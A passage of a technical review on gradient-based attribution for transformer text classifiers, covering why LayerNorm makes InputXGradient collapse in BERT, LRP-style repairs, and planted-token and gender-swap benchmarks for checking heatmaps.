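If $x = (1, 2, 3)$ and the output is the first coordinate after LayerNorm, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.816. The normalised vector is therefore (−1.225, 0, 1.225), and the output is −1.225.

| Input vector | Gradient | L2 norm | Sum of gradient | InputXGradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (.204, −.408, .204) | .5 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 4, 6) | (.102, −.204, .102) | .25 | 0 | 0 |

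Doubling the vector leaves the output at −1.225 but halves the gradient's L2 norm. In both rows, the gradient is far from zero but perpendicular to the vector.

Published results support the separate steps. Xu and colleagues, studying why LayerNorm helps training, proved that a gradient passed back through it has a mean of exactly zero and a variance that shrinks with the square of the input's spread. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to every input leaves LayerNorm's output exactly unchanged, but that scaling the inputs does so only if $\varepsilon = 0$. This is why, in theory, the signed mean is exactly zero but InputXGradient is only almost zero.

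How close the score comes to zero depends on the model's $\varepsilon$. BERT uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$. Proposition 3.2 implies that a fraction of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the score then remains for a vector with a variance of .002, a value chosen here for illustration. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors will be much larger than what remains. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a common setting in other models, about .5% of the score would remain, which is well above rounding error and could still rank the tokens sensibly. The ranking would be close to that of InputXGradient computed after LayerNorm, except that tokens with a small variance would rank higher.

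A user may not notice any of this, because heatmap software often divides all scores by the largest one. The BERT example in the documentation of LXT, a library for a related method, does this. Even if all the scores are rounding errors, the largest still appears in full colour.

Saliency with the L1 or L2 norm avoids the collapse but is biased toward tokens whose input vectors have a small spread. If two tokens matter equally after LayerNorm, but one has an input vector with half the spread of the other's, the one with the smaller spread gets twice the score. This could affect a test that adds a new token to the vocabulary. If the new token's vector is unusually small, Saliency will rank it higher than its effect on the classifier justifies. Taking the gradient after LayerNorm would remove this bias.

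### Which models the derivation covers

The derivation requires LayerNorm to be the first operation on the input vector. BERT meets this condition because its first LayerNorm acts on the sum of the word, position and segment vectors. ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, has no position or segment vectors at the input. It applies LayerNorm to the word embedding alone and introduces position later, inside attention, so the derivation covers its word embeddings directly.

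In GPT-2 and Llama, each block adds its result to a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, which starts as the unnormalised input vector. GPT-2 normalises the vectors on their way into each block, whereas BERT normalises after each block (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). Doubling a token's input vector in GPT-2 leaves the input to the first block unchanged, but it doubles the vector to which the block's result is added. Later blocks therefore receive a different mixture of the two, so the logit can change.

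*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies the residual stream as the reason a full transformer is not automatically insensitive to scale. In the model studied, attention outputs grew longer than the vectors in the stream during training, which partly compensated by reducing the stream's influence. If the same happens in a language model, its InputXGradient scores will be small but not zero. They will reflect how the logit responds when the original embedding gets slightly more weight relative to what the blocks have added, which is quite different from whether the word mattered.

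The result for added constants applies to more models than the result for scaling. A constant added to every coordinate of a GPT-2 input vector stays in the residual stream to the end, but LayerNorm is applied to the stream before each block uses it and before the final output is computed. Each LayerNorm subtracts the constant, so the signed mean of the gradient is zero in GPT-2 as well. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so neither result holds for Llama.

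| Model | What happens to the input vector | InputXGradient of the whole input vector | Signed mean of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Word, position and segment vectors added, then LayerNorm | Almost zero | Zero |
| ModernBERT | Word vector, then LayerNorm | Almost zero | Zero |
| GPT-2 | Word and position vectors added, then kept in the residual stream | Not forced to zero | Zero |
| Llama | Word vector kept in the residual stream | Not forced to zero | Not forced to zero |

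For the first three models, the mathematics predicts that the signed mean will rank tokens no better than chance, while the norms may still work. The table does not show that InputXGradient works on GPT-2 or Llama. In a grammar test, Arras and colleagues found that InputXGradient was close to random on the smaller of two GPT-2 models, so the method must have other weaknesses on that model.

### The choice of embedding

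In BERT, the result also depends on which vector the user multiplies by the gradient. Write $w$, $p$ and $s$ for a token's word, position and segment vectors. All three have the same gradient $g$. Their sum has a score of almost zero, so

$$w \cdot g \approx -(p + s) \cdot g$$

If a user multiplies only the word embedding by its gradient, each score equals the combined score of the position and segment vectors with the sign reversed, though the scores may look normal.

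If we ignore the segment vector, the vector (1, 2, 3) in the example above could be the sum of a word vector (1, 1, 3) and a position vector (0, 1, 0). The word then scores .41 and the position −.41. If the word vector were instead (0, 2, 3) and the position vector (1, 0, 0), the word would score −.20 and the position .20. The word's score changes sign even though the network receives the same input and computes the same output in both cases.

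A token with a large gradient will tend to have a word score with a large absolute value, so ranking tokens by absolute score may still pick out some important ones. The sign of the score is much harder to interpret as evidence for or against the class.

Software makes this choice easy to overlook. LXT's BERT example uses only the word embeddings, though with a modified gradient. If the user takes the output of the embedding block, after LayerNorm, neither of the two equations above applies, because BERT's first attention layer uses the normalised vector directly. Three papers could therefore all report "InputXGradient on BERT" when one had scores near zero, another had position scores with the sign reversed, and the third had more useful scores.

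### Why Integrated Gradients may not help

With a baseline of zero and the whole summed embedding $x$ scaled together, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the points $\alpha x$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In BERT, LayerNorm turns nearly all of these points into the same vector, so the network computes the same output along almost the entire path. At each point the gradient is $g/\alpha$. With $m$ evenly spaced points from $1/m$ to 1, the score for the word embedding is

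$$w \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{g}{k/m} = (w \cdot g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k}$$

The sum on the right is the same for every token, and it is about 4.5 with the 50 points that Mehri and colleagues use. Integrated Gradients therefore multiplies every InputXGradient score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. The scores for the whole summed embedding remain close to zero with either method.

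Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in output between baseline and input, but that holds only for the exact average of the gradients along the path. The output changes only where $\alpha$ is very close to zero and the variance of the scaled vector is no larger than $\varepsilon$. With BERT's $\varepsilon$ and a variance of .002, that happens below an $\alpha$ of about .00002. Capturing the change would take tens of thousands of evenly spaced points.

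Integrated Gradients could still rank tokens differently from InputXGradient with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the same variance, because the change then takes place around $\alpha = .07$ and a 50-point path would capture part of it. The rankings can also differ if the user scales only the word embedding, without the position and segment vectors, or chooses a nonzero baseline. In those cases the direction of the summed vector changes along the path, and LayerNorm doesn't cancel that change.

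### The repair

Ali and colleagues' remedy changes the gradient and leaves the network's output as it is. When computing an explanation, they treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants:

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\,[p_{ij}]_{\text{const}}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\left[\sqrt{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right]_{\text{const}}}$$

Then they run ordinary InputXGradient. In PyTorch, they add the detach command in each of these places so that backpropagation skips the bracketed terms. Both components are now linear and conserve the scores. In Ali and colleagues' measurements, the method took 0.012 seconds per text, compared with 0.017 for plain InputXGradient.

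In the LayerNorm example, holding the divisor at .816 changes the gradient to (.816, −.408, −.408). Its dot product with (1, 2, 3) is −1.225, exactly the output. The word vector (1, 1, 3) now scores −.82 and the position vector (0, 1, 0) scores −.41, so both have a share of the output. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that conservation fails in models like BERT if an explanation leaves out the position vectors' share, as LXT's example does. The signed mean is still zero, because the three gradient values still sum to zero. Xu and colleagues' theorem also shows that the mean stays zero when only the divisor is held constant.

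The repair is a form of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, a method from 2015 that starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. At a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to output $j$. Arras and colleagues prove that InputXGradient gives the same result at such a layer.

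Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two transformers, one trained on film reviews and the other on images of digits. They plotted the sum of the scores for each example against the network's output. The sums of the repaired scores were much closer to the output, and the small remaining errors probably came from constant terms in the linear layers. For digits, the sums of the plain scores even tended to fall as the output rose. The inputs were embeddings with position information, but the paper does not specify whether they came before or after an embedding LayerNorm. In the removal tests, the LayerNorm change accounted for most of the improvement.

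Shrinking a token's vector slightly before LayerNorm leaves the logit unchanged, so plain InputXGradient correctly gives a score of zero. But someone looking for the evidence behind a prediction wants to know what the word contributed, and shrinking its vector is a poor substitute for removing the word. The repaired score divides the output among the tokens while holding the attention weights and divisors fixed. This is closer to what the user wants, but those weights and divisors would also change if the word were missing.

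### AttnLRP

With fixed attention weights, a token gets no credit for attracting attention or for directing it elsewhere. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the repair for LayerNorm but passes part of the score back through the attention weights. When two quantities are multiplied, each receives half of the score. At the softmax, AttnLRP applies ordinary InputXGradient, which loses some of the score. Achtibat and colleagues justify this loss by noting that softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. They regard this default as a built-in constant that no token should get credit for.

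Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, too, is InputXGradient on a modified network. To halve the score at a product $ab$, one replaces it with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}ab + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}ab\right]_{\text{const}}$$

which has the same value but half the gradient. Their version ran nearly twice as fast on BERT as the original software.

The table applies the three methods to the earlier attention example, where the output was .73.

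| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGradient | .93 | 0 | .20 | 1.12 |
| Ali and colleagues' repair | .73 | 0 | 0 | .73 |
| AttnLRP | .41 | 0 | .05 | .46 |

Only the repair conserves the output. All three methods give the second token a score of zero because its value is zero. But deleting that token would raise the output from .73 to 1, since the first token would then receive all the attention. Saliency does show some sensitivity to the second token, giving it a score of .07.

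*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a further problem with splitting scores in half. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 in any order. But the rule gives the three factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 if a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. Two networks that always produce the same output can therefore get different explanations.

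Plain InputXGradient gives each factor 24 in both cases, which is how much the output would fall if that factor were set to zero, but the scores add up to 72. Conservation and agreement with removal are separate goals, and no method can achieve both for a product. You et al. also compared the two LRP methods on BERT sentiment classifiers. The repair by Ali et al. agreed better with the effect of removing single tokens, although AttnLRP had done better in other removal tests. Treating the attention weights as constant helped most in the middle and later layers.

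### Saturation

Gradients can also be small because the network has saturated, so its output no longer responds to small changes in the input. The simplest case is the function described earlier that rises to 1 and then stays flat. Saturation shrinks the gradient itself, so both Saliency and InputXGradient work less well, whereas LayerNorm leaves a gradient of normal length at right angles to the embedding, so Saliency can still work.

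Transformers can saturate in several places. When an attention head gives a token a weight $p$, the weight's sensitivity to that token's match score is $p(1-p)$, which is .25 at $p = .5$ but only about .01 at $p = .99$. A head that gives nearly all its weight to a planted token therefore passes back almost no gradient through its weights, although the token's content still has a strong effect. BERT's standard classifier also applies tanh to the vector at the opening marker, and the slope of tanh is only about .01 at an input of 3.

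Repeated evidence can also produce zero gradients. Suppose "zq" occurs twice in a review and either occurrence is enough for a confident "negative". A simple model is $f = \min(1, a + b)$, with $a = b = 1$ when both occurrences are present. Both gradients are then zero. Removing one occurrence leaves the output at 1, so their effect is visible only when both are removed and the output falls to 0.

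You et al. describe a less obvious case, in which the match scores are large but nearly equal. Attention then looks evenly spread and the gradient differs little between tokens, even though removing a single token could change the output considerably.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to address saturation. It helps when the path to the baseline passes through a region where the output still responds to changes in the input. In BERT, scaling the whole embedding towards zero barely changes what the later layers receive until the very end of the path, because LayerNorm undoes the scaling. Those layers are therefore just as saturated at nearly every sampled point as at the original input.

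LRP deals with part of the problem by replacing the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh at 3, this ratio is .33 instead of .01. But this doesn't help with $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat for $x > 1$. At $x = 2$, the ReLU unit outputs zero, so the ratio is zero and LRP assigns the whole output to the constant 1. AttnLRP keeps the ordinary gradient at the attention softmax, so a saturated head still passes little relevance back through its attention weights.

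## Tests with planted tokens

The formulas predict that in BERT the norm of the gradient can pick out important tokens, while the signed mean cannot and InputXGradient often will not. Bastings and colleagues ran experiments that can test these predictions, although their aim was to find out which method developers should use to check whether a classifier has learned a shortcut. A shortcut is a simple rule, such as letting one token decide the label.

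### The protocol

The protocol has six steps. The developer chooses a type of shortcut and the tokens that will carry it, then builds a training set that mixes ordinary and synthetic texts, and a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. Next, the developer trains one model on the original data and another with the same architecture on the mixed data, and checks from their accuracy that only the second has learned the shortcut. Finally, the developer scores the tokens with each attribution method and compares the highest-scored tokens with the planted ones.

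Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut. In the table, "zeroa" and "onea" are nonsense tokens from their later summary of the work, and "ctx" stands in for a third special token.

| Shortcut | Rule | Tokens in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "zeroa" means class 0 and "onea" means class 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "ctx" also occurs | 2 |
| Ordered pair | If both "zeroa" and "onea" occur, whichever comes first gives the class | 2 |

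To make a synthetic text, Bastings and colleagues picked an ordinary text and a class at random, inserted the tokens for that class at random positions and changed the label to match. In their example for the ordered pair, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" belongs to class 0, the negative class. Without "onea", the sentence keeps its original positive label. The training data also include ordinary texts with only one of the two tokens and an unchanged label, so the model can't rely on either token alone.

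Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) reused the procedure in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*. They left 75% of the original texts unchanged and inserted a single special token into each of the other 25% without changing the label. They then added synthetic texts equal in number to 25% of the original data, so the planted rule determined the label of one in five texts in the mixed set.

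The experiments used three English datasets with two classes each. SST2 contains short film-review texts averaging 20 tokens, and IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments of varying length, 9% of them toxic. A single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. For each combination of dataset and shortcut, Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, a recurrent network that they set up to read the text in both directions.

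Every model trained on mixed data classified at least 99.7% of the fully synthetic test texts correctly. Models trained on the original data did no better on those texts than chance, which is 50% because the class was random. Both checks therefore passed. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, and got very similar results.

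These checks are weaker for the token in context. Every text in the synthetic test set contains "ctx", so a model that ignored it and relied only on "zeroa" or "onea" would also score 100%. Its correct mask would contain one token instead of two, and a perfect heatmap could get a precision of only .5. Training discourages ignoring "ctx", because the model would often be wrong on ordinary texts that contain "zeroa" or "onea" without it, but accuracy on the synthetic test set can't rule this out.

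### Results on BERT and the LSTM

The table shows precision@k for BERT, where $k$ is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. The L1 and L2 norms gave the same results. Integrated Gradients uses gradients of the logit, and its baseline is either zero or the embedding of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text and replaced hidden words with the token for unknown words.

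| BERT | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L1 or L2 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Signed mean, logit | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 | .41 | .45 | .44 |
| Signed mean, probability | .43 | .45 | .42 | .39 | .34 | .41 | .44 | .46 | .44 |
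| InputXGradient | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask token | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 | .69 | .50 | .47 |
| LIME | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.00 | .59 | .78 |

Saliency with either norm found nearly every planted token. Its lowest precision was .87, for the token in context in long IMDB reviews. The mean rank there still rounds to 2, the best possible value for two tokens, so a planted token that missed the top two was usually third. InputXGradient's precision was only .29 to .59, although it used the same gradients.

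On the LSTM, InputXGradient did better than Saliency in seven of the nine tests:

| LSTM | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 order | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB order | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | .95 | .50 | .51 | 1.00 | .50 | .52 | .37 | .54 | .56 |
| Signed mean | .28 | .23 | .28 | .25 | .27 | .20 | .59 | .48 | .60 |
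| InputXGradient | 1.00 | .76 | .92 | 1.00 | .35 | .81 | 1.00 | .68 | .88 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | 1.00 | .72 | .83 | .99 | .67 | .80 | 1.00 | .95 | .95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | .84 | .85 | 1.00 | .66 | .80 | 1.00 | .85 | .66 |
| Random | .06 | .10 | .10 | .00 | .01 | .01 | .03 | .07 | .06 |

InputXGradient would have looked perfect on the LSTM if the test had used only single-token shortcuts. On the two-token "token in context" shortcut on IMDB, its precision fell to .35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 for a random order. One of the two tokens must often have been near the bottom of the ranking, where InputXGradient puts evidence against the class. Saliency had a precision of about .5 on all the two-token shortcuts, which is what a method gets if it finds one of the two tokens each time.

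The mean ranks for Toxicity show how far down the ranking the missing tokens were. The best possible mean rank is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Bastings and colleagues report the random order only for the LSTM.

| Mean rank on Toxicity | BERT single | BERT context | BERT order | LSTM single | LSTM context | LSTM order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 13 |
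| Signed mean, logit | 48 | 70 | 72 | 6 | 31 | 21 |
| InputXGradient | 33 | 88 | 69 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero | 33 | 88 | 69 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 1 | 77 | 21 | 1 | 8 | 33 |
| Random | – | – | – | 27 | 36 | 36 |

On the LSTM, Saliency put the single token first in only 37% of comments, but its mean rank was 2, so most of the misses were narrow. With the ordered pair, Saliency and the signed mean had similar precision (.56 and .60), but to see both planted tokens, a developer would have to read 13 tokens on average with Saliency and 21 with the signed mean.

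LIME was the best alternative to Saliency on BERT and found single tokens almost as reliably, but only with enough altered copies. Its precision for the single token on Toxicity was .67 with 100 copies and .98 with 1,000, and going to 3,000 added little. Using the mask token instead of the unknown-word token as the replacement lowered precision from .88 to .62 for the token in context on SST2. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because the mask token never appears during fine-tuning, whereas the unknown-word token does.

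Integrated Gradients depended heavily on its baseline. With the mask token as the baseline, it found 99% of the single tokens on IMDB. With the embedding of BERT's padding token as the baseline and gradients computed from the probability, precision on SST2 was .81 for the single token and .10 for the ordered pair. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut in advance has no easy way to choose the right baseline.

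### Why InputXGradient fails on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suggest that Saliency works better on BERT than on the LSTM because BERT has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and may make the gradient less noisy. They did not test this by removing the connections. A less noisy gradient also can't explain the whole pattern, because it should help InputXGradient too, and InputXGradient did worse on BERT.

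The LayerNorm derivation offers another explanation. Bastings and colleagues do not discuss it, so what follows is an inference from their published figures. It starts from an oddity in the results. On BERT, InputXGradient put the single token first far more often than a random order would, yet its mean rank was about as bad as random or worse. This can happen if the planted token nearly always gets an extreme score, positive in some texts and negative in others. Suppose it ranks first in a share $p$ of the texts and last in the rest. If the texts have an average of $L$ tokens, the mean rank is about

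$$R = p + (1-p)L$$

Solving for $L$ gives the text length this pattern would require. The random ranks provide an independent estimate of the true length, because the average rank of one token in a random order is $(L+1)/2$.

| Single token | Length from random ranks | Length required by InputXGradient | Length required by signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| IMDB | 239 | 257 | 223 |
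| Toxicity | 53 | 55 | 81 |

The lengths agree fairly well, given that the random ranks come from the LSTM and BERT's tokenizer splits some words into pieces. The exception is the signed mean on Toxicity, where comments vary a lot in length, so failures on a few long ones could have raised the mean rank. If the token had instead landed at a random place whenever it missed the top, InputXGradient's mean rank on SST2 would have been about 8 rather than 17.

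InputXGradient therefore seems to have given the planted token a score of large magnitude in most texts, but with the wrong sign in many of them. Ranking by absolute score would probably have raised its precision considerably, but Bastings and colleagues report only the signed ranking. Their advice against InputXGradient still holds for anyone who uses the sign to judge whether a token supports the class.

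LayerNorm can also explain the signed mean's precision. If the gradient is taken before LayerNorm, its coordinates sum to exactly zero in theory, and only rounding errors remain. These errors are larger when the numbers being added are larger. The planted token has by far the largest gradient, so it also tends to have the largest rounding error, with an arbitrary sign. It should then rank first in about half of the texts and last in the other half. The signed mean's precision should therefore be just under .5, better than the chance level that a simpler argument predicts, even though the scores contain no useful information about direction. The observed values were .34 to .46.

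The difference between the two signed-mean rows supports this reading. These classifiers have a single sigmoid output, so with exact arithmetic the logit and the probability would give identical rankings. Bastings and colleagues report one set of results for both on the LSTM, but on BERT the precision differs by up to .04. Rounding errors would produce such a difference, but they could dominate only if the true mean were almost exactly zero, which suggests that the gradient was taken before LayerNorm.

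On BERT, InputXGradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline have the same precision to two decimals in all nine tests, and their mean ranks differ by at most one. The derivation predicts this match if Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input vector before LayerNorm. Integrated Gradients should then give the same result whether it starts from the logit or the probability. On BERT with a zero baseline, the two versions did have the same precision. Their precision differed by up to .21 on the LSTM, which has no LayerNorm at its input, and by up to .42 on BERT with the mask-token baseline, where the direction of the vector changes along the path.

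The paper refers only to the "input word embedding", so it is unclear which vector InputXGradient multiplied by its gradient. If it used the whole input vector, the scores would have been almost zero, and rounding errors should have separated the logit and probability versions, as they did for the signed mean. But Bastings and colleagues report a single row for both. InputXGradient may have used only the word vector, in which case the score would equal the negative of the position and segment vectors' contribution. But the match with Integrated Gradients would then require code that shrinks the whole input and multiplies by only part of it. Alternatively, the model's $\varepsilon$ may have been larger than BERT's usual value, leaving a small but meaningful remainder.

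Rerunning the protocol with LayerNorm's divisor held constant would directly test whether LayerNorm is the main cause. If it is, InputXGradient should improve sharply on BERT and barely change on the LSTM.

### A test that found 12%

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) got a very different result from a planted-token test in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They altered 30% of the training examples in SST, the source of SST2, adding "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones. They then fine-tuned BERT and checked how often each method gave one of these words the highest score. The gradient did so in 12.1% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 13.5%.

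Bastings and colleagues attribute these low figures to the reduction, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the signed coordinates instead of taking a norm. When Bastings and colleagues switched from a norm to the signed mean in their own tests on SST2, the precision for a single token fell from 99% to 41%. This large drop still leaves the gap between 41% and 12% unexplained.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the words were planted. "Dragon" was always planted in positive reviews and "lizard" in negative ones, so the classifier could often get the label right from the original words. Some heatmaps that highlighted another word may therefore have been correct. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the planted class at random.

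The reduction also poorly explains the Integrated Gradients result. That method normally sums its coordinate scores, and averaging them only divides each sum by 768, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Its low accuracy is more likely due to the baseline or to how the tokens were planted. With a zero baseline, Bastings and colleagues found a precision of only .29 on the single-token version of SST2.

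Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut. Some IMDB reviews include a rating such as "8/10", which largely reveals the label. In 100 test reviews with ratings, they confirmed that the classifier used the ratings. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. The gradient ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of the reviews, and Integrated Gradients did so in 78%. These results are much better than those for "dragon" and "lizard", but ranking a token in the top five is also easier than ranking it first.

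Their main proposal was to look for shortcuts in the training data as well. A heatmap can highlight only words in the text being explained, whereas their method finds the training texts most relevant to a prediction and looks there for words that suggest a shortcut. The best version identified "dragon" or "lizard" in 99% of cases, but this doesn't prove that the classifier relied on those words. That version compares the training texts most similar to the review, as BERT represents them, with the least similar ones. If BERT simply grouped reviews by sentiment, "dragon" would still stand out because it occurred in many positive reviews and no negative ones.

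### Later uses of the protocol

Ebert and colleagues used planted tokens to test whether Saliency could reveal a shortcut across a whole dataset. They trained BERT on SST2 with a token-in-context shortcut, computed L2 Saliency for the test texts that the model assigned to class 0, and kept the five highest-scored tokens of each text. They then grouped the texts into three clusters by those tokens and their scores. One cluster contained all 227 synthetic texts and no others.

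This agrees with the earlier result but tests the scores less strictly, because a cluster can be perfect even if a planted token ranks fourth or fifth in many texts. Clustering the final vectors at BERT's opening marker, without any token scores, also separated the synthetic texts perfectly. Simpler representations did much worse. For example, a cluster based on how strongly each word is associated with the predicted class contained 226 of the 227 synthetic texts, but they made up only 22% of the cluster.

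The advantage of Saliency was clearer with the ratings in IMDB. Among 2,500 reviews that BERT classified as negative, 245 contained a numeric rating. Clustering by Saliency put half of these in one group, where 98% of the reviews had a rating. With the vectors at the opening marker, only 12% of the reviews in the best cluster had one. For most of the ratings that Saliency missed, at most one digit was among the top five tokens. Integrated Gradients performed poorly on this task. Ebert and colleagues conclude that patterns in real data are subtler than planted ones and don't determine the label as strictly.

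*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), draws on these findings to recommend against relying much on InputXGradient for models other than LSTMs. It shows a sentence for which a small sentiment classifier's InputXGradient scores have the opposite sign from those of the other methods. One sentence is weak evidence, but a reversed sign is what one would expect from the mean ranks on BERT.

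Other work still uses settings that did poorly in the planted tests or that the tests did not cover. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on shortcuts, identifies shortcut tokens by taking those with the highest Integrated Gradients scores, with all-zero word embeddings as the baseline. Bastings and colleagues reported low figures for the zero baseline, but they tested only the usual sum of each token's coordinate scores, whereas *DBR* takes the L2 norm. The norm keeps positive and negative coordinates from cancelling, so those figures may not apply to *DBR*. Its choice of tokens would need its own test with a known shortcut.

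### How far the results extend

Bastings and colleagues' figures come from one training run and one saved model for each setting. This matters most for InputXGradient on BERT, where its precision for a single token was .29 on SST2 and .59 on IMDB. Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell whether the datasets caused the difference. If the sign of the planted token's score is partly arbitrary, another training run on the same data could give quite a different figure. This is less of a concern for Saliency, because its results were high for all nine BERT models.

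The planted tokens were also new to the model. To make the rule unambiguous, Bastings and colleagues used tokens that did not occur in the original data and added them to the vocabulary. They report that their BERT models have 109,483,009 parameters, exactly as many as the standard model plus one output unit. The new tokens therefore probably replaced unused entries in BERT's vocabulary, whose vectors had not been trained on real occurrences of a word.

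If the planted tokens' word vectors are unusually small, LayerNorm gives Saliency an unfair advantage. BERT adds position and segment vectors to the word vector before LayerNorm, which limits this effect. Bastings and colleagues do not report the lengths of the word vectors, so the possible advantage is untested. Planting rare but ordinary words with random labels would test it. The IMDB ratings suggest that Saliency doesn't depend entirely on new tokens, since digits are already in BERT's vocabulary. However, Saliency missed many more of the ratings than of the planted tokens.

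A planted token that fully determines the label is easy for Saliency to find, because it may have a much larger effect than any other token. Finding it doesn't show that Saliency can rank ten words that each contribute a little. Bastings and colleagues tested only shortcuts made of specific tokens. They suggest further rules based on exactly how many times a token occurs or how far apart two tokens are. Some shortcuts are harder to express as a mask. For example, a model that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share, and then a correct heatmap might have to highlight almost everything.

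The results also may not hold for newer models. Bastings and colleagues warn that models of a different size or depth may behave differently, and recommend repeating the protocol for each new combination of task and model. LIT's *Components and Features* lists both gradient norms and InputXGradient as options for explaining text generated by GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. In GPT-2 and Llama, LayerNorm or RMSNorm does not force InputXGradient to zero, so its poor results on BERT are not a good guide to its performance on these models. Saliency's success on BERT also doesn't guarantee sharp heatmaps for them. Liu and colleagues, who work on large language models, describe plain gradient maps as often noisy and poor at isolating the relevant input, though they cite this as a general problem, not as a result of a planted-token test.

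## Tests on natural sentences whose evidence is known

A planted token is usually new to the model and is often enough to determine the label on its own. Ordinary words already have meanings that the model learned in pretraining, and the evidence in a sentence may be spread across several of them. Some researchers have therefore built masks from ordinary words, by changing only the gendered words of a sentence, by using subject-verb agreement, or by joining sentences of different classes. Their results differ on whether Saliency or InputXGradient is better.

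### Sentences that differ only in gender

GECOBench, whose final version Wilming and colleagues published in January 2026, tests classifiers that label a sentence as male, female or non-binary. The sentences come from Wikipedia articles on popular classic books. Each sentence has a human subject, a main verb in the third person singular and at most 30 tokens. Four annotators marked the gendered words by hand, after an attempt to automate the labelling with GPT-4 gave inconsistent results. The dataset has 1,610 sentences in three versions each, or 4,830 in total, and 966 of these form the test set.

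There are two variants of the dataset. One changes only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, and the other changes every gendered word:

| Version | Subject only | All gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She touches the heart of her Aunt. |
| Male | He touches the heart of his Aunt. | He touches the heart of his Uncle. |
| Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Aunt. | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. |

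In the female version, the subject-only mask contains "she" and "her", and the all-words mask also contains "Aunt". The subject-only task is harder because the classifier must ignore the gender of other characters.

A classifier that ignored everything that changes between the three versions would give them all the same label and get only one right. The trained models do far better, so they must use words that change. They may also use words outside the mask, such as the verb. Wilming and colleagues print one sample mask, for "Paul loves his dog", which marks "Paul" and "his" but not "loves". This is correct if the only alternatives are male and female. But if the non-binary version uses "They love", the verb form also carries information about the label, and a classifier could get about two thirds of the labels right from the verb alone. If the masks for the three-way task leave out the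 verb, the scoring penalizes heatmaps that highlight it, even though it is real evidence.

The subject-only variant also has a problem with pronouns. In a sentence like "She reads his letter", "his" refers to another character, so it stays the same in all three versions and the mask leaves it out. But in many other sentences "his" indicates a male subject. A classifier that handles grammar poorly might therefore use "his" here too, and a correct heatmap would show it.

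### GECOBench on BERT and on a one-layer model

Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of BERT to see how pretraining affects the explanations. They also trained a small model from scratch, with 64-dimensional embeddings and a single attention layer. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Classifier | All gendered words | Subject only |
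|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no training on the task | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT, classifier only | Fixed | Fixed | Trained | 98.7% | 90.2% |
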